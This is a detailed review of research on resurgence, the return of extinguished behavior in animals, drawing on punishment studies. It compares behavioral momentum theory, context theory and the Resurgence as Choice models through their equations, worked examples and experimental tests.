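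In *Effects of punishing target response during extinction on resurgence and renewal*, Kuroda, Gilroy and colleagues (2020) rewarded zebrafish for an alternative in Phase 2 while the target went unrewarded. For some fish, the target also produced a shock. These fish gave up the target faster and showed less resurgence. Resurgence was therefore smaller with punishment in two of these three comparisons using shock, but no different in the experiments using lost points. When Martinez‐Perez and colleagues combined their own results with earlier research on various punishers and species, they found no systematic effect on resurgence. Strong shock may be an exception, but too few experiments have tested it to say.

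If too little experience of extinction caused resurgence, as Leitenberg and colleagues proposed, punishment should make the return larger. In Okouchi's study, the penalized students lost points only 1 to 20 times in Phase 2. Yet those who had once earned points with the target did not return to it significantly more than the unpenalized students. Kuroda and colleagues found more *renewal* after punishment, but the groups were responding at different rates by the end of Phase 2, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

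None of these studies directly tested whether punishment only delays the return. Okouchi's penalized students went back to the target in the first test session, so losing points caused no obvious delay. The shocked rats in the 2015 experiment had only five test sessions, compared with 15 in Rawson and Leitenberg's, so the experiment can't rule out a later return.

### Separating the end of punishment from the loss of reward

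In all of these experiments, the penalty on the target and the reward for the alternative end together at the start of Phase 3. If the target then returns, either change could be responsible. Okouchi's unpenalized students also returned to the target, so the end of a penalty isn't necessary for the effect. It might still be sufficient, and testing that requires a group that goes through punishment without any alternative.

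Nall, Rung and Shahan (2019), in *Resurgence of a target behavior suppressed by a combination of punishment and alternative reinforcement*, included such a group. They also did not use extinction in Phase 2. Pressing the target lever still produced food, but now it also produced a mild foot shock. Only one of the two groups of rats could also earn food by poking their noses into an opening. In Phase 3, the experimenters removed the shock and all the food. Only the rats that had lost the alternative source of food went back to pressing the lever.

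Nall and Shahan (2019), in *Resurgence of punishment-suppressed cocaine seeking in rats*, ran a similar experiment with cocaine. They argue that people who stop using cocaine usually do so because of its consequences, not because it has become unavailable. Their rats first earned cocaine by pressing a lever. In Phase 2, the lever still delivered cocaine but also a mild shock, and one group could earn food pellets with another response. When the shock, the cocaine and the pellets all stopped, cocaine seeking returned only in the group that had earned pellets.

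In a second experiment, Nall and Shahan took away the pellets but left the shock and the cocaine in place, and cocaine seeking did not return.

| Original reward | What stopped in Phase 3 | What continued | Did the target return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Alternative's food, shock, target's food | Nothing | Yes |
| Food | Shock, target's food (no alternative) | Nothing | No |
| Cocaine | Alternative's food, shock, cocaine | Nothing | Yes |
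| Cocaine | Shock, cocaine (no alternative) | Nothing | No |
| Cocaine | Alternative's food | Shock, cocaine | No |

These rats resumed pressing when punishment ended and the alternative source of food was lost at the same time, but not when only one of these happened. This may be because a rat that has stopped pressing can't discover that the shock is gone until it presses again, and losing its other source of food gives it a reason to try.

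In these experiments, whenever the shock ended, the food or cocaine for the target response ended too. They therefore don't show what a rat does when the shock stops but the lever still delivers food or cocaine, which is the position of a drug user whose probation has just expired. The remifentanil experiment comes closer, but those rats had also received an injection that could have set off the relapse.

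Fontes, Todorov and Shahan found in *Punishment of an alternative behavior generates resurgence* (2018) that punishing the alternative can itself trigger resurgence. A penalty meant to prevent a relapse can therefore cause one if it mistakenly falls on the replacement instead of the old behavior.

### When the old behavior still pays

A good enough alternative can displace a behavior without punishment or extinction. This matters to clinicians because withholding the reward for destructive behavior can be unsafe or impractical, as Brown, Greer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Resurgence following differential reinforcement of alternative behavior implemented with and without extinction*. They add that quantitative theories of resurgence predict different results for treatments with and without extinction once conditions for the alternative get worse.

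Researchers who study alcohol use have tested this kind of displacement in rats. In Phase 1 of one experiment, pressing a lever produced alcohol. In Phase 2, pressing still produced alcohol, but the rats could now earn food by not pressing for a set time, which restarted with each press. Pressing fell almost to zero. When the experimenters then stopped both the food and the alcohol, pressing increased again.

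Since pressing no longer earned alcohol, this is resurgence rather than reacquisition, but it is less surprising than resurgence after extinction. These rats had never had a long run of unrewarded presses, so as far as they had learned, the lever still delivered alcohol. They had left it alone because food was worth more to them, and in Phase 3 food was no longer available.

In another experiment, rats chose between alcohol and sucrose, a sugar. Each choice led to a period in which the rat could work only for the reward it had chosen. Four of the five rats consistently preferred sucrose. When the experimenters stopped delivering sucrose but changed nothing else, all five worked more for alcohol. The rats could have been switching to the option that was still rewarded. The result shows how easily a displaced behavior can return, but it is poor evidence that the behavior would persist without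 its reward.

This result contrasts with Nall and Shahan's second experiment. In both experiments, the drug remained available when the alternative reward stopped, but only the cocaine rats still received shocks, and only they stayed away from the drug. Continued punishment may therefore suppress a behavior that would otherwise return as soon as the alternative reward stops. The experiments also differed in the drug, the alternative reward and how the rats made their choice, so a direct test would have to vary the shock within a single procedure.

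Longer experience with an alternative may at least slow the return to a behavior that is still reinforced. In one experiment, rats could press levers for alcohol or food, and a tone signaled that five presses would earn food. While this tone was in use, the rats worked less for alcohol, though it was as available as before. They went back to working for it when the experimenters switched to a different tone. But the more sessions the rats had spent with the first tone, from 1 to 16, the more they pressed the food lever before making five presses for alcohol.

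## Two theories: behavioral momentum and change of context

A theory of resurgence has to explain why a rat goes back to a lever that still delivers nothing, and why it presses it more than a rat that never had an alternative does. According to behavioral momentum theory, rewards for the alternative strengthen the old behavior even while they suppress it. According to context theory, the rat learned in Phase 2 only that the old lever is useless while the other one delivers food.

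### Momentum as a metaphor

*Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect* (Nevin and Grace, 2000) compares a behavior to a moving body. The behavior's rate corresponds to the body's velocity, and its resistance to change corresponds to the body's mass. A truck and a bicycle can travel at the same speed, but the truck is harder to stop. To compare the "mass" of two behaviors, experimenters train an animal to respond under two signals, such as two key colors, with more food under one. They then disrupt both behaviors equally, for instance by feeding the animal before the session. Responding usually falls by a smaller proportion under the signal paired with more food.

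In behavioral momentum theory, how fast an animal responds depends on how closely reward is tied to the response, while the response's persistence depends on how much reward the animal receives in that situation, from any source. Free food should therefore slow a behavior down but make it more persistent. Trask and colleagues report that this holds even when the free reward is of another kind. Free milk made rats' pressing for pellets more persistent, and free food did the same for pressing for alcohol. In *Behavioral momentum and relapse of extinguished operant responding*, Podlesnik and Shahan (2009) found that extra free food in the original training increased the resurgence of pigeons' pecking, as well as its reinstatement and renewal.

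In a resurgence experiment, the rat earns rewards for the alternative behavior in the same chamber as the target lever. If every reward in a situation makes behavior there more persistent, these rewards should also make pressing the target lever more persistent.

### The momentum equation

Shahan and Sweeney (2011), in *A model of resurgence based on behavioral momentum theory*, turned this idea into a quantitative model. Fisher, Greer and colleagues (2018), in *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory*, give the version that Nevin and Shahan adapted for clinicians:

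B_t/B_0 = 10^[−t(c + dr + pR_a)/(r + R_a)^0.5]

- B_t is the rate of the target behavior at time t, and B_0 is its average rate in Phase 1. The ratio is the fraction of the original rate that remains.
- t is the time since the target stopped earning rewards, counted here in sessions. It keeps running through Phase 3.
- c is the disruption caused by breaking the link between the target and its reward.
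- r is the number of rewards per hour in Phase 1.
- d scales the disruption caused by the disappearance of those rewards. The more often food used to come, the more its absence changes the situation, so d multiplies r.
- R_a is the number of rewards per hour for the alternative in Phase 2.
- p scales how strongly the alternative's rewards disrupt the target.
- The exponent 0.5 is a square root, which means that persistence grows less than proportionally with reward.

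The terms in the numerator suppress the target, and those in the denominator make it persist. R_a appears in both. While the alternative produces rewards, R_a's effect in the numerator outweighs its effect in the denominator, so the target is suppressed. When Phase 3 begins, R_a in the numerator drops to zero because there are no more rewards to disrupt the target. R_a in the denominator keeps its Phase 2 value because the rewards the animal received in this situation have already added to the target's strength.

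Suppose c = 1, d = 0.001, p = 0.05, r = 120 and R_a = 360, and Phase 2 lasts ten sessions. In the first session, the numerator is 1 + 0.12 + 18 = 19.12 and the denominator is √480, or about 21.9. The exponent is −0.87, so the target occurs at 13% of its original rate. By the tenth session, the exponent is −8.7 and the target has almost disappeared. In the first session of Phase 3, t is 11 and the 18 drops out, so the numerator is 11 × 1.12 = 12.32 and the denominator is still 21.9. The exponent is −0.56, and the target returns to 27% of its original rate.

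For a rat that went through extinction without an alternative, the numerator in session 11 is also 12.32, but the denominator is √120, or about 11. Its target behavior is at 7.5%. The table adds a case with a leaner alternative.

| Alternative's rewards per hour in Phase 2 | Session 1 | Session 10 | Session 11 (first of Phase 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (extinction alone) | 79% | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| 60 | 49% | 0.1% | 12% |
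| 360 | 13% | Practically 0% | 27% |

The values of c, d and p are only illustrative. Researchers estimate these parameters by fitting the equation to data, and the estimates vary considerably between animals.

Because t keeps growing, the predicted return also fades, falling to about 14% by the seventh session of Phase 3 in the example. The equation also covers partial cuts in reward. If the alternative's rate falls from 360 to 45 rewards an hour instead of to zero, the target returns to only 2%. Since R_a is part of an exponent, the target's rate grows exponentially with the size of the cut, as Shahan, Browning and colleagues found in rats.

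### Results that went against the equation

Fisher and colleagues derive four predictions from the model. Resurgence should be greater after richer reward in Phase 1, after richer reward for the alternative in Phase 2, after a shorter Phase 2, and when the change from reward to extinction is harder to notice. Clinicians still use the first three. *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* (Mitteer, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) compares treatments designed around them in 24 data sets. However, animal experiments have cast serious doubt on the predictions about reward rates and the length of Phase 2.

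**Reward rates.** Craig and Shahan (2016) tested both predictions about rates in one experiment. In Phase 1, rats earned food at a high or a low rate by pressing the target lever. In Phase 2, nose pokes into an opening produced food at a high rate, at a low rate or not at all.

Among the rats with no alternative, those with the richer Phase 1 stopped making the target response sooner, although the model predicts that they should persist longer. The equation can produce this reversal, because a richer Phase 1 also makes the loss of food more disruptive through the term dr. But with the example's values, the reversal begins only above 1,000 rewards an hour, nearly three times what a VI 10-second schedule can deliver.

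Rats with a lean alternative kept pressing the target longer than rats with no alternative. The equation predicts the opposite unless p is very small. In the table, target responding falls to 49% in one session with a lean alternative, but only to 79% under extinction alone.

In Phase 3, rats pressed the target about equally often whether the alternative had been rich or lean. Pressing rose only in the rats with the rich alternative, because theirs had fallen further beforehand. The equal pressing is the most damaging result for behavioral momentum theory. If the alternative's rewards strengthen the target, rats that received more of them should press it more, and in the example the predicted difference is large, 27% against 12%.

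Results on the length of Phase 2 treatment are mixed. Leitenberg, Rawson and Mulick found less resurgence after 27 sessions than after 3, as the model predicts, but Winterbauer, Lucke and Bouton found no detectable difference among 4, 12 and 36 sessions.

Defenders of the model pointed out that the rats in the later experiment were rewarded for every tenth press of the alternative, so they earned more food as they got faster, which might have offset the extra time in extinction. However, the difference in food is far too small to cancel a ninefold difference in treatment length. The three groups averaged about 3.4, 3.9 and 5.3 rewards a minute, by estimates taken from the published graphs. With these reward rates and the other values from the example, the equation predicts a return to 49%, 17% and 1% of the original rate.

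When the alternative's reinforcement rate changes during Phase 2, whoever applies the equation must choose which rate to put in the denominator. The original model used the rate at the end of the phase. Sweeney and Shahan suggested using the average rate instead, after results that the original version could not explain. Schepers and Bouton's experiments, in which rats received rich and lean schedules in different orders or alternated between reward and no reward, test both versions.

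| Comparison | Prediction from the final rate | Prediction from the average rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean to rich, against constantly rich | Same resurgence | Less after lean to rich | Less after lean to rich |
| Rich to lean, against lean to rich | Less after rich to lean | Same resurgence | Less after rich to lean |
| Alternating, against constantly rich | Same resurgence | Less after alternating | Less after alternating |
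| Alternating, against a constant schedule with the same average | More after alternating | Same resurgence | Less after alternating |

Each version gets some of the comparisons right, but neither can explain the last one.

The equation accounts for the rate of reward but not the kind, so it treats 120 grain pellets an hour the same as 120 sucrose pellets an hour. But in Bouton and Trask's experiment with rats, only the kind of pellet used in Phase 2 prevented resurgence. The equation predicts that the other kind would also have kept target responding near zero, because R_a in the numerator would have stayed the same.

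### What momentum theorists kept and revised

Proponents of momentum theory have since accepted much of this criticism. They still think the theory can account for reinstatement and renewal, but they regard its extension to resurgence as conceptually flawed and unable to fit the newer data.

They now propose, more narrowly, that the alternative's rewards make a target behavior more persistent only if they are available together with the target's own rewards in a distinctive situation. Podlesnik and Shahan's pigeons met this condition because they received the extra food under the same color and in the same phase as the food they earned by pecking. Rats in an ordinary resurgence experiment do not meet it, because the alternative is rewarded only after rewards for the target have stopped.

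Under this revision, the alternative's rewards no longer strengthen the target, so R_a has to come out of the denominator. The predicted rate in the first session of Phase 3 then falls from 27% to 7.5%, exactly the rate after extinction alone. The target would still rise from near zero when the disruption ended, but it would never exceed the rate of a rat that had no alternative. In Winterbauer and Bouton's experiment it did exceed that rate, so the narrower theory does not explain the most distinctive feature of resurgence.

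Even the narrower claim is in some doubt. If reward gives a signal the power to strengthen behavior, a signal paired with frequent food should affect an animal's work differently from one paired with rare food. At least one attempt to find such a difference failed.

Shahan himself later developed a replacement with Craig, *Resurgence as Choice* (2016), which derives resurgence from the processes that govern any choice between two options.

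### Losing a reward as a change of context

Context theory starts from renewal, the return of an extinguished behavior when the context changes. The behavior returns when a rat is tested in the chamber where it was trained, but also when it is tested in a new chamber, whether training and extinction took place in different chambers or in the same one. Leaving the place of extinction is therefore enough to bring the behavior back, even without a chamber that encourages it. Bouton and his colleagues conclude that extinction teaches an animal to hold back a particular response in a particular context, and that this learning carries over to other contexts less well than the original learning does.

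Trask and colleagues list drug states, hunger and mood, as well as places, among the things that can serve as contexts. They argue that the regular arrival of food can too. In Phase 2, the rat learns to stop making the target response while food keeps coming. In Phase 3, the food stops, which for the rat resembles being moved to another room. The sequence corresponds to renewal in a new chamber, because the rat learns to press under one set of conditions, learns to stop under a second, and is tested under a third.

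This requires animals to be able to treat food as a signal as well as a reward. Two experiments outside the resurgence literature suggest that they can. In 1993 work by Bouton and colleagues, rats learned that a tone meant food, and later that it no longer did. One group received extra free food between the tones during the first stage, and another received it during the second. When the experimenters later added free food to a test, the first group responded to the tone more and the second group responded less, so the food's effect depended on what the rats had learned in its presence.

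Ostlund and Balleine (2007) separated the two roles of food more directly. They trained rats on two responses and two foods. A free delivery of food 2 signaled that response 1 would earn food 1, and a free delivery of food 1 signaled that response 2 would earn food 2. After extinguishing both responses, they gave the rats free food again. Each food revived the response it had *preceded* in training, not the one that had earned it. This was still true after the experimenters made the food less valuable to the rats, so its value as a reward could not explain the effect.

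### Evidence from resurgence and renewal

Context theory explains several findings about resurgence. Lean reward leads to less resurgence because a session with little food is similar to a session with none. Thinning the schedule helps for the same reason, and it helps most when the lean sessions come last, since the final change is then smallest. On/off training reduces resurgence because the test then presents nothing new. A longer Phase 2 makes little difference because more practice in one context does not help the learning transfer to another. Momentum theory can also explain the effect of lean reward and the benefit of ending on a lean schedule, but it does not easily explain the rest.

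Trask and Bouton looked for stronger evidence by combining a change of food with a change of place. Their rats pressed a lever in chamber A for one kind of pellet. The experimenters then extinguished the pressing in chamber B while delivering free pellets of a second kind. Back in chamber A, the rats pressed again, as expected from renewal, but they pressed less when pellets of the second kind were arriving. Pellets of the first kind had no such effect, so the reduction depended on the food having been present during extinction, not on food in general distracting the rats from the lever.

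In another experiment, some rats were tested in chamber B, where extinction had taken place. They too pressed more without the second kind of pellet than with it, so removing the pellets was enough to bring back some pressing, even though the chamber had stayed the same since extinction and the rats had never performed an alternative behavior. The effects of changing the chamber and removing the pellets were additive. Kincaid, Lattal and Spence (2015) similarly found that pigeons showed more resurgence when the key changed color at the same time as reward stopped.

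These experiments are good evidence that food can act as part of a context, but they do not show that a change of context accounts for all of resurgence. An animal that loses its food also has a reason to look for another source, and context theory does not take this into account.

### Whether context theory can be tested

The main objection to context theory is that it is too flexible. It has no equation and does not specify in advance how large a change must be before the animal treats it as a new context. A defender can therefore explain either result, concluding that the animal noticed the change if the target returns, or that the two situations were similar enough if it doesn't. Clinicians who need quantitative predictions must use other theories. *On the Prospective Application of Behavioral Momentum Theory and Resurgence as Choice* (2025) reviews the two quantitative models in its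 title as tools for planning treatment.

In the context theory, going from one pellet at a time to several is as much a change as going from several to one, but only making the reward worse reliably brings the old behavior back. A defender could reply that extra food only strengthens the signal under which the rat learned to hold back the old behavior. That may be right, but the theory did not imply it beforehand, and it would have explained resurgence more easily if increases had caused it too.

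In another experiment, Sweeney and Shahan put each of 12 pigeons through two versions of Phase 2, repeating the original training in between. In one version, the alternative response produced food for five sessions and stopped producing it in the sixth. In the other, it produced food in sessions 1, 3 and 5 but not in 2, 4 and 6. In the sixth session, the birds pecked the old key equally little in both versions. Momentum theory predicts this because t is 6 in both. Context theory seems to predict more pecking after the five steady sessions, because the birds had not yet learned to leave the old key alone when the alternative produced no food.

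Trask and colleagues reply that the alternative was on a VI 60-second schedule, which may have been lean enough to prevent resurgence by itself. But on the same schedule, the birds had pecked the old key more in the second session when reinforcement of the alternative stopped than when it continued. Pecking rates in the sixth session were also so low that a real difference could have gone unnoticed, so the experiment doesn't settle the matter. It does show how easily the theory can be reconciled with an unfavorable result when nobody has measured which schedules pigeons can tell apart.

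The best reply to the objection is that context theory has made risky predictions about direction, though not about size. Bouton and Trask predicted that the target would return when the kind of food changed but its rate did not, and this prediction could easily have failed. So could the prediction that Trask later confirmed, that a cue paired with the alternative's food would reduce resurgence only if it came from sessions in which the target was undergoing extinction. The reversed schedules are weaker evidence because the idea that lean reward early in Phase 2 would help came from an unexpected result in an earlier experiment, although Schepers and Bouton then tested it directly.

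Context theory has not had similar success in explaining the effects of different amounts of food. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that neither theory easily explains why resurgence was similar after VI 10-second and VI 30-second schedules, or after VI 10-second and VI 17.5-second schedules. Context theory could explain the similarity if rats found each of these schedules equally different from no food. Experimenters could test this separately by training rats to choose one lever after a period with food on a given schedule and another lever after a period without food. If the rats' accuracy predicted how much they returned to the target behavior in a resurgence experiment, it would provide a measure of context change that is independent of the resurgence the theory is meant to explain.

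## The choice model of resurgence

According to the matching law, which Richard Herrnstein proposed in 1961, an animal divides its responses among its options in proportion to the rewards it gets from each. A rat that gets three quarters of its food from one lever should make about three quarters of its presses on that lever.

Shahan and Craig built Resurgence as Choice (RaC) on this law. In their model, the rat always chooses between the target and the alternative according to their value. When lever B stops producing food in Phase 3, it quickly loses value. Lever A is then worth more relative to B, although A has not improved, and the rat moves some of its pressing back to A. Anything else that makes the alternative less valuable should have a similar effect, so the theory fits the broad definition of resurgence in terms of worsening conditions. Unlike context theory, it implies that a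 larger reward for the alternative should not bring the old behavior back.

### From past rewards to present value

In Phase 3 neither lever produces food, so a rat that matched its presses to its current rewards would have nothing to go on. The model needs a memory, and a rule for how much each past session counts. RaC adapts the temporal weighting rule, which Devenport and Devenport proposed in 1994 in work on foraging chipmunks and ground squirrels:

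w_x = (1/t_x^c) / Σ(1/t_i^c)

Here w_x is the weight of session x and t_x is its age. The latest session has an age of 1, the one before it an age of 2, and so on. The sum in the denominator runs over all sessions so far, so the weights add up to 1.

The exponent c controls how strongly recent sessions dominate:

c = λr + 1

In this formula, r is the average rate at which a behavior has earned rewards over all the sessions so far, and λ is a free parameter, which researchers adjust to fit the data. With λ at 0.005 and an average of 200 rewards an hour, c is 2, and the latest of ten sessions carries 65% of the total weight, compared with 34% when c is 1. A behavior with a richer history should therefore lose a larger proportion of its value in the first sessions without reward. This could explain why Craig and Shahan's rats without an alternative gave up the target behavior sooner after a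 richer Phase 1.

The value of each behavior is the weighted sum of its reward rates, R_x, in all past sessions:

V = Σ w_x R_x

Applying the formula to each lever gives V_T for the target and V_Alt for the alternative. By the matching law, the target's share of responding is then V_T/(V_T + V_Alt). *How do animals weigh conflicting information about reward sources over time?* describes this as a widely used decision rule, however researchers average past rewards. The combination of this rule with temporal weighting later became known as the "temporally weighted matching law". Behaviorist Book Club's *Basic and applied research on extinction bursts* uses the name in summarizing, for clinicians, a 2023 paper on the brief surge in a behavior that can occur when its own reward stops.

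### A worked example

Suppose λ is 0, so c is 1. A rat earns 120 rewards an hour from the target for five sessions, then 360 an hour from the alternative for five sessions, then nothing.

At the end of Phase 2, the five alternative sessions have ages 1 to 5, and the reciprocals of these ages sum to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 2.283. The five target sessions have ages 6 to 10, and their reciprocals sum to 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + 1/9 + 1/10 = 0.646. The two sums total 2.929, so V_T = 120 × 0.646/2.929 = 26.5 and V_Alt = 360 × 2.283/2.929 = 280.6. The target has about 9% of the total value as the test begins.

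After five sessions without food, every earlier session is five sessions older. The reciprocals of the ages add up to 0.389 for the target sessions, 0.646 for the alternative sessions, and 3.318 for all sessions. V_T has fallen to 14.1 and V_Alt to 70.0, so the target's share is about 17%.

The target's share rises because old experience loses weight more slowly than new experience. When one more session passes, the newest alternative session goes from an age of 1 to 2, and its reciprocal halves. The oldest target session goes from 10 to 11, and its reciprocal shrinks by only about a tenth. If every session lost the same proportion of its weight, as in exponential averaging, the share would not change. Under temporal weighting, it keeps rising toward 25%, the target's share of all the food the rat has earned from the two levers.

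### From value to pressing

A rising share doesn't guarantee more pressing. Both values fell in the example, the target's by almost half and the alternative's by three quarters, and a rat for which neither lever is worth much may simply stop working. RaC therefore adds a third term to the denominator:

B_T = kV_T / (V_T + V_Alt + 1/A), with A = a(V_T + V_Alt)

B_T is the number of target responses per minute, and k is the maximum possible rate. A stands for invigoration, the idea that valuable options make an animal more active in general. As the values of the two options fall, A falls with them and 1/A grows, which lowers responding on both levers. The free parameter a sets the strength of this effect.

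The next table continues the example with k at 100 responses a minute and three illustrative values of a.

| Session | Target's share of value | Rate if a = 0.001 | Rate if a = 0.0001 | Rate if a = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last of Phase 2 | 8.6% | 8.5 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| Phase 3, first | 11.6% | 11.3 | 9.2 | 3.2 |
| Phase 3, second | 13.5% | 12.9 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| Phase 3, third | 14.8% | 13.8 | 8.6 | 1.8 |
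| Phase 3, fifth | 16.7% | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.1 |

With the middle value, pressing rises and then fades, as it usually does in experiments. With the largest value, pressing is still rising after five sessions. With the smallest, the rat's vigor falls faster than the target's relative value rises, so there is no resurgence.

The middle value also fits the results of the experiment that provided the strongest evidence against momentum theory. In that experiment, Craig and Shahan compared a high rate of reinforcement for the alternative behavior, a low rate and none. Suppose the low rate is 60 rewards an hour and everything else stays the same.

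| Alternative in Phase 2 | Target rate, last session of Phase 2 | Target rate, first session of Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 360 an hour | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| 60 an hour | 12.6 | 9.2 |
| None | 6.5 | 4.9 |

As in the experiment, target pressing rises only after the loss of the rich alternative, and it reaches the same rate as after the loss of the lean one. A rat that has lost an alternative also presses the target more than a rat that never had one, although V_T is the same for both. The difference comes from the alternative's remaining value, which competes with the target but also keeps A higher.

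This success depends heavily on the value of a, however. If a is ten times as large, the model gives rates in the first session of Phase 3 of 11 after the rich alternative, 32 after the lean one and 34 after none, so the rat that never had an alternative presses the most. RaC can therefore fit Craig and Shahan's results, but it would have predicted them only if other experiments had already fixed the value of a.

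### What RaC got wrong

On/off training revealed a more basic problem with RaC. If the rat in the example gets food for the alternative in only the first, third and fifth sessions of Phase 2, the target's history is the same as before, so V_T doesn't change. The rat has earned less food from the alternative, so V_Alt is lower, and the target's share at the start of the test is 12% instead of 9%. With a at 0.0001, RaC predicts 10.9 target presses a minute in the first test session, compared with 9.2 after constant reward. Real rats show less resurgence after on/off training than after constant reward.

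RaC mispredicts the effect of on/off training because it assumes that rats learn only how much food each lever has produced. Rats in the model can't learn that a session without food for B (the replacement) is also a session without food for A (the old behavior), which is what context theorists think on/off training teaches.

RaC also predicts the wrong pattern of change at the test. In the model, values drift as sessions age, so responding changes gradually from Phase 2 to Phase 3. In the example, target pressing rises from 7.8 to 9.2 and stays there for another session. Rats that have had food for the alternative every day tend to show a sharp jump in the first session without it, followed by a decline. A slow drift in value cannot easily produce that jump. Shahan and colleagues found this pattern in their 2025 experiment, where the rats with constant reward pressed the target more through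 much of the first test session.

### Adding what reward signals

Shahan, Browning and Nall revised the model by borrowing from context theory. In Resurgence as Choice in Context (RaC2), food for the alternative has a second effect besides adding to V_Alt. It also signals that the target isn't producing anything at the moment, and its absence can come to signal that neither lever is producing anything. Two new terms represent these signals:

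B_T = kV_T / (V_T + d1·V_Alt + d0/A)

B_Alt = k·d1·V_Alt / (V_T + d1·V_Alt + d0/A)

The term d1 biases the rat toward the alternative while the alternative is earning food. The term d0 biases it toward pressing neither lever when there is no food for the alternative. If both equal 1, the equations are those of RaC. Each bias grows with experience along a simple learning curve:

d1 = d_m(1 − e^(−x_on))

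d0 = d_m(1 − e^(−x_off))

Here x_on is the number of sessions with food for the alternative, x_off is the number without it, and d_m is the asymptote that both biases approach. A bias reaches 63% of d_m after one session of the relevant kind and 95% after three. This fits the finding that three on/off cycles bring most of the benefit.

A rat that received constant reward in Phase 2 reaches the test with a strong bias toward the alternative (d1) and no experience of sessions without food. The first such session removes that bias at once, when the bias toward not pressing (d0) has only begun to develop. A rat with on/off training already has a strong d0 when the test starts.

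The table below gives the results for the example, with a set to 0.0001. The values of d_m are 2.70 for constant reward and 10.30 for on and off sessions of equal length, as estimated by Shahan and colleagues in 2025. Whichever bias does not apply in a session is set to 1.

| Session | RaC, constant reward | RaC, on/off training | RaC2, constant reward | RaC2, on/off training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
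| Last of Phase 2 | 7.8 | 10.1 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Phase 3, first | 9.2 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Phase 3, second | 9.2 | 9.9 | 6.5 | 1.7 |
| Phase 3, third | 8.6 | 8.5 | 5.2 | 1.3 |

RaC2 corrects both errors. After constant reward, target pressing more than doubles in the first session of the test and then declines. After on/off training, it stays low throughout the test.

### The fit to the 2025 experiment

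Shahan and colleagues fitted RaC2 to their experiment with off sessions of different lengths. Animals get better at telling a signal for no food from a signal for food as the ratio of the first signal's duration to the second's increases, and the improvement is linear. Shahan and colleagues therefore assumed that d_m increases linearly with x, the length of the off sessions divided by the length of the on sessions:

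d_m = 7.60x + 2.70

The estimates for constant reward (x = 0) and for equal sessions (x = 1) determine this line, which gives the values for the groups in between. With off sessions half as long as the on sessions, d_m is 7.60 × 0.5 + 2.70 = 6.50, and with 5-minute off sessions it is about 4. For the rats whose off sessions lengthened from 5 to 30 minutes, d_m rose from about 4 to 10.30.

The model accounted for 94% of the variance across all 205 data points, using five free parameters: k, a, λ and the two estimates of d_m.

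That percentage is less impressive than it sounds. The 205 points are group averages, 41 from each of the five groups, so the model did not have to describe any individual rat. Much of the variance is also easy to explain because it comes from large differences that any sensible model would predict. The rats press the alternative a lot while it earns food, and they press the target very little by the end of Phase 2.

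The three groups without a d_m of their own are a better test, because a single straight line had to supply the value for all of them. The test was still not fully independent, because Shahan and colleagues chose the line's two endpoints to minimize the errors for all five groups together, so data from these three groups helped to set the line.

Most of the model's errors were in the off sessions of Phase 2. For the rats with 5-minute off sessions, the model predicted too small a rise in target pressing and too small a drop in alternative pressing. For the rats with 30-minute off sessions, it predicted a larger difference in target pressing between on and off days than occurred. One likely reason is that RaC2 measures time in whole sessions. Rats press the target most in the first minutes without food, so a 5-minute session consists almost entirely of that early burst, while the average for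 a 30-minute session also includes a long quiet period. A minute-by-minute version might be more accurate.

The line also rises without limit. Off sessions twice as long as the on sessions would give a d_m of 17.9, but nobody knows whether the benefit would keep growing. A group with 10-minute off sessions would be a safer test of the theory, because the line gives a d_m of about 5.2 for it, and researchers could calculate the predicted resurgence before running the experiment.

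### What could refute the model

The signaling terms improve RaC but add free parameters. RaC has three, k, a and λ. RaC2 has at least one more, and it may need a separate d_m for each kind of treatment. The higher d_m after on/off training was estimated from data in which on/off training worked, so it measures the effect more than it explains it, unless something outside the experiment, such as the line for the length of off sessions, restricts its possible values.

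RaC2 makes some predictions that don't depend on fine adjustment. In *Phase duration and resurgence*, Smith and Greer (2022) derive two: that a longer Phase 1 should increase resurgence and that a longer Phase 2 should decrease it. Winterbauer, Lucke and Bouton's rats did show more resurgence after longer Phase 1 training. The prediction about Phase 2 has weaker support. For the rat in the example, RaC predicts about 11, 4 and 1 target presses a minute in the first test session after 4, 12 and 36 sessions of Phase 2 with constant reward, and RaC2 gives nearly the same figures. Winterbauer and his colleagues used these three lengths and detected no difference, while Shahan, Browning and Nall later found a small effect.

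The predicted figures depend on the example's other parameters, but changing λ can't make old target sessions lose weight more slowly than they do in the example. This is because c can't be less than 1 unless λ is negative. Equally strong resurgence across a wide range of Phase 2 lengths, in a study large enough to detect a moderate decline, would be hard to reconcile with temporal weighting.

The weighting rule can also be tested without a resurgence experiment. While an animal is away from the chamber, all its past sessions get older together, so its preference should drift back toward the option that used to be better. Van Allsburg and Shahan (2025), in *Further examining how animals weigh conflicting information about reward sources over time*, report that the rule has predicted this recovery well for delays of less than 48 hours, but that earlier results over longer delays were inconsistent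 with it. One explanation they investigated is that animals go back to exploring at random after a long break, which would complicate the test because random exploration also raises the share of an option the animal had nearly abandoned. In the example, the target's share would rise from 9% toward 25% under the weighting rule, and toward 50% if the rat pressed the two levers at random.

The matching law is only approximately true. According to *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward*, most studies find that animals "undermatch", choosing the better option less often than the law prescribes. RaC has no term for undermatching, so it should tend to predict too little target pressing late in Phase 2, when the alternative is much better. The bias d1 in RaC2 lowers the predicted rate further.

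Both versions also lack a term for the kind of food, so the equations can't predict Bouton and Trask's finding that only free pellets of the Phase 2 kind prevented resurgence. The reasoning behind RaC2 can account for the result, since only those pellets had ever signaled that the target behavior wouldn't earn food. To predict it, though, the equations would need a rule for which events count as a signal.

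So far, RaC's closest competitors have been other versions of RaC. In *Modeling and quantifying resurgence in the Evolutionary Theory of Behavior Dynamics*, Klapes, Falligant and Hagopian (2023) simulated artificial organisms whose behavior changes by a process modeled on natural selection. They replicated a study with human participants by putting these organisms through the three phases, and the target behavior returned. They then fitted two models based on RaC to the results and compared them using a method that penalizes each additional free parameter.

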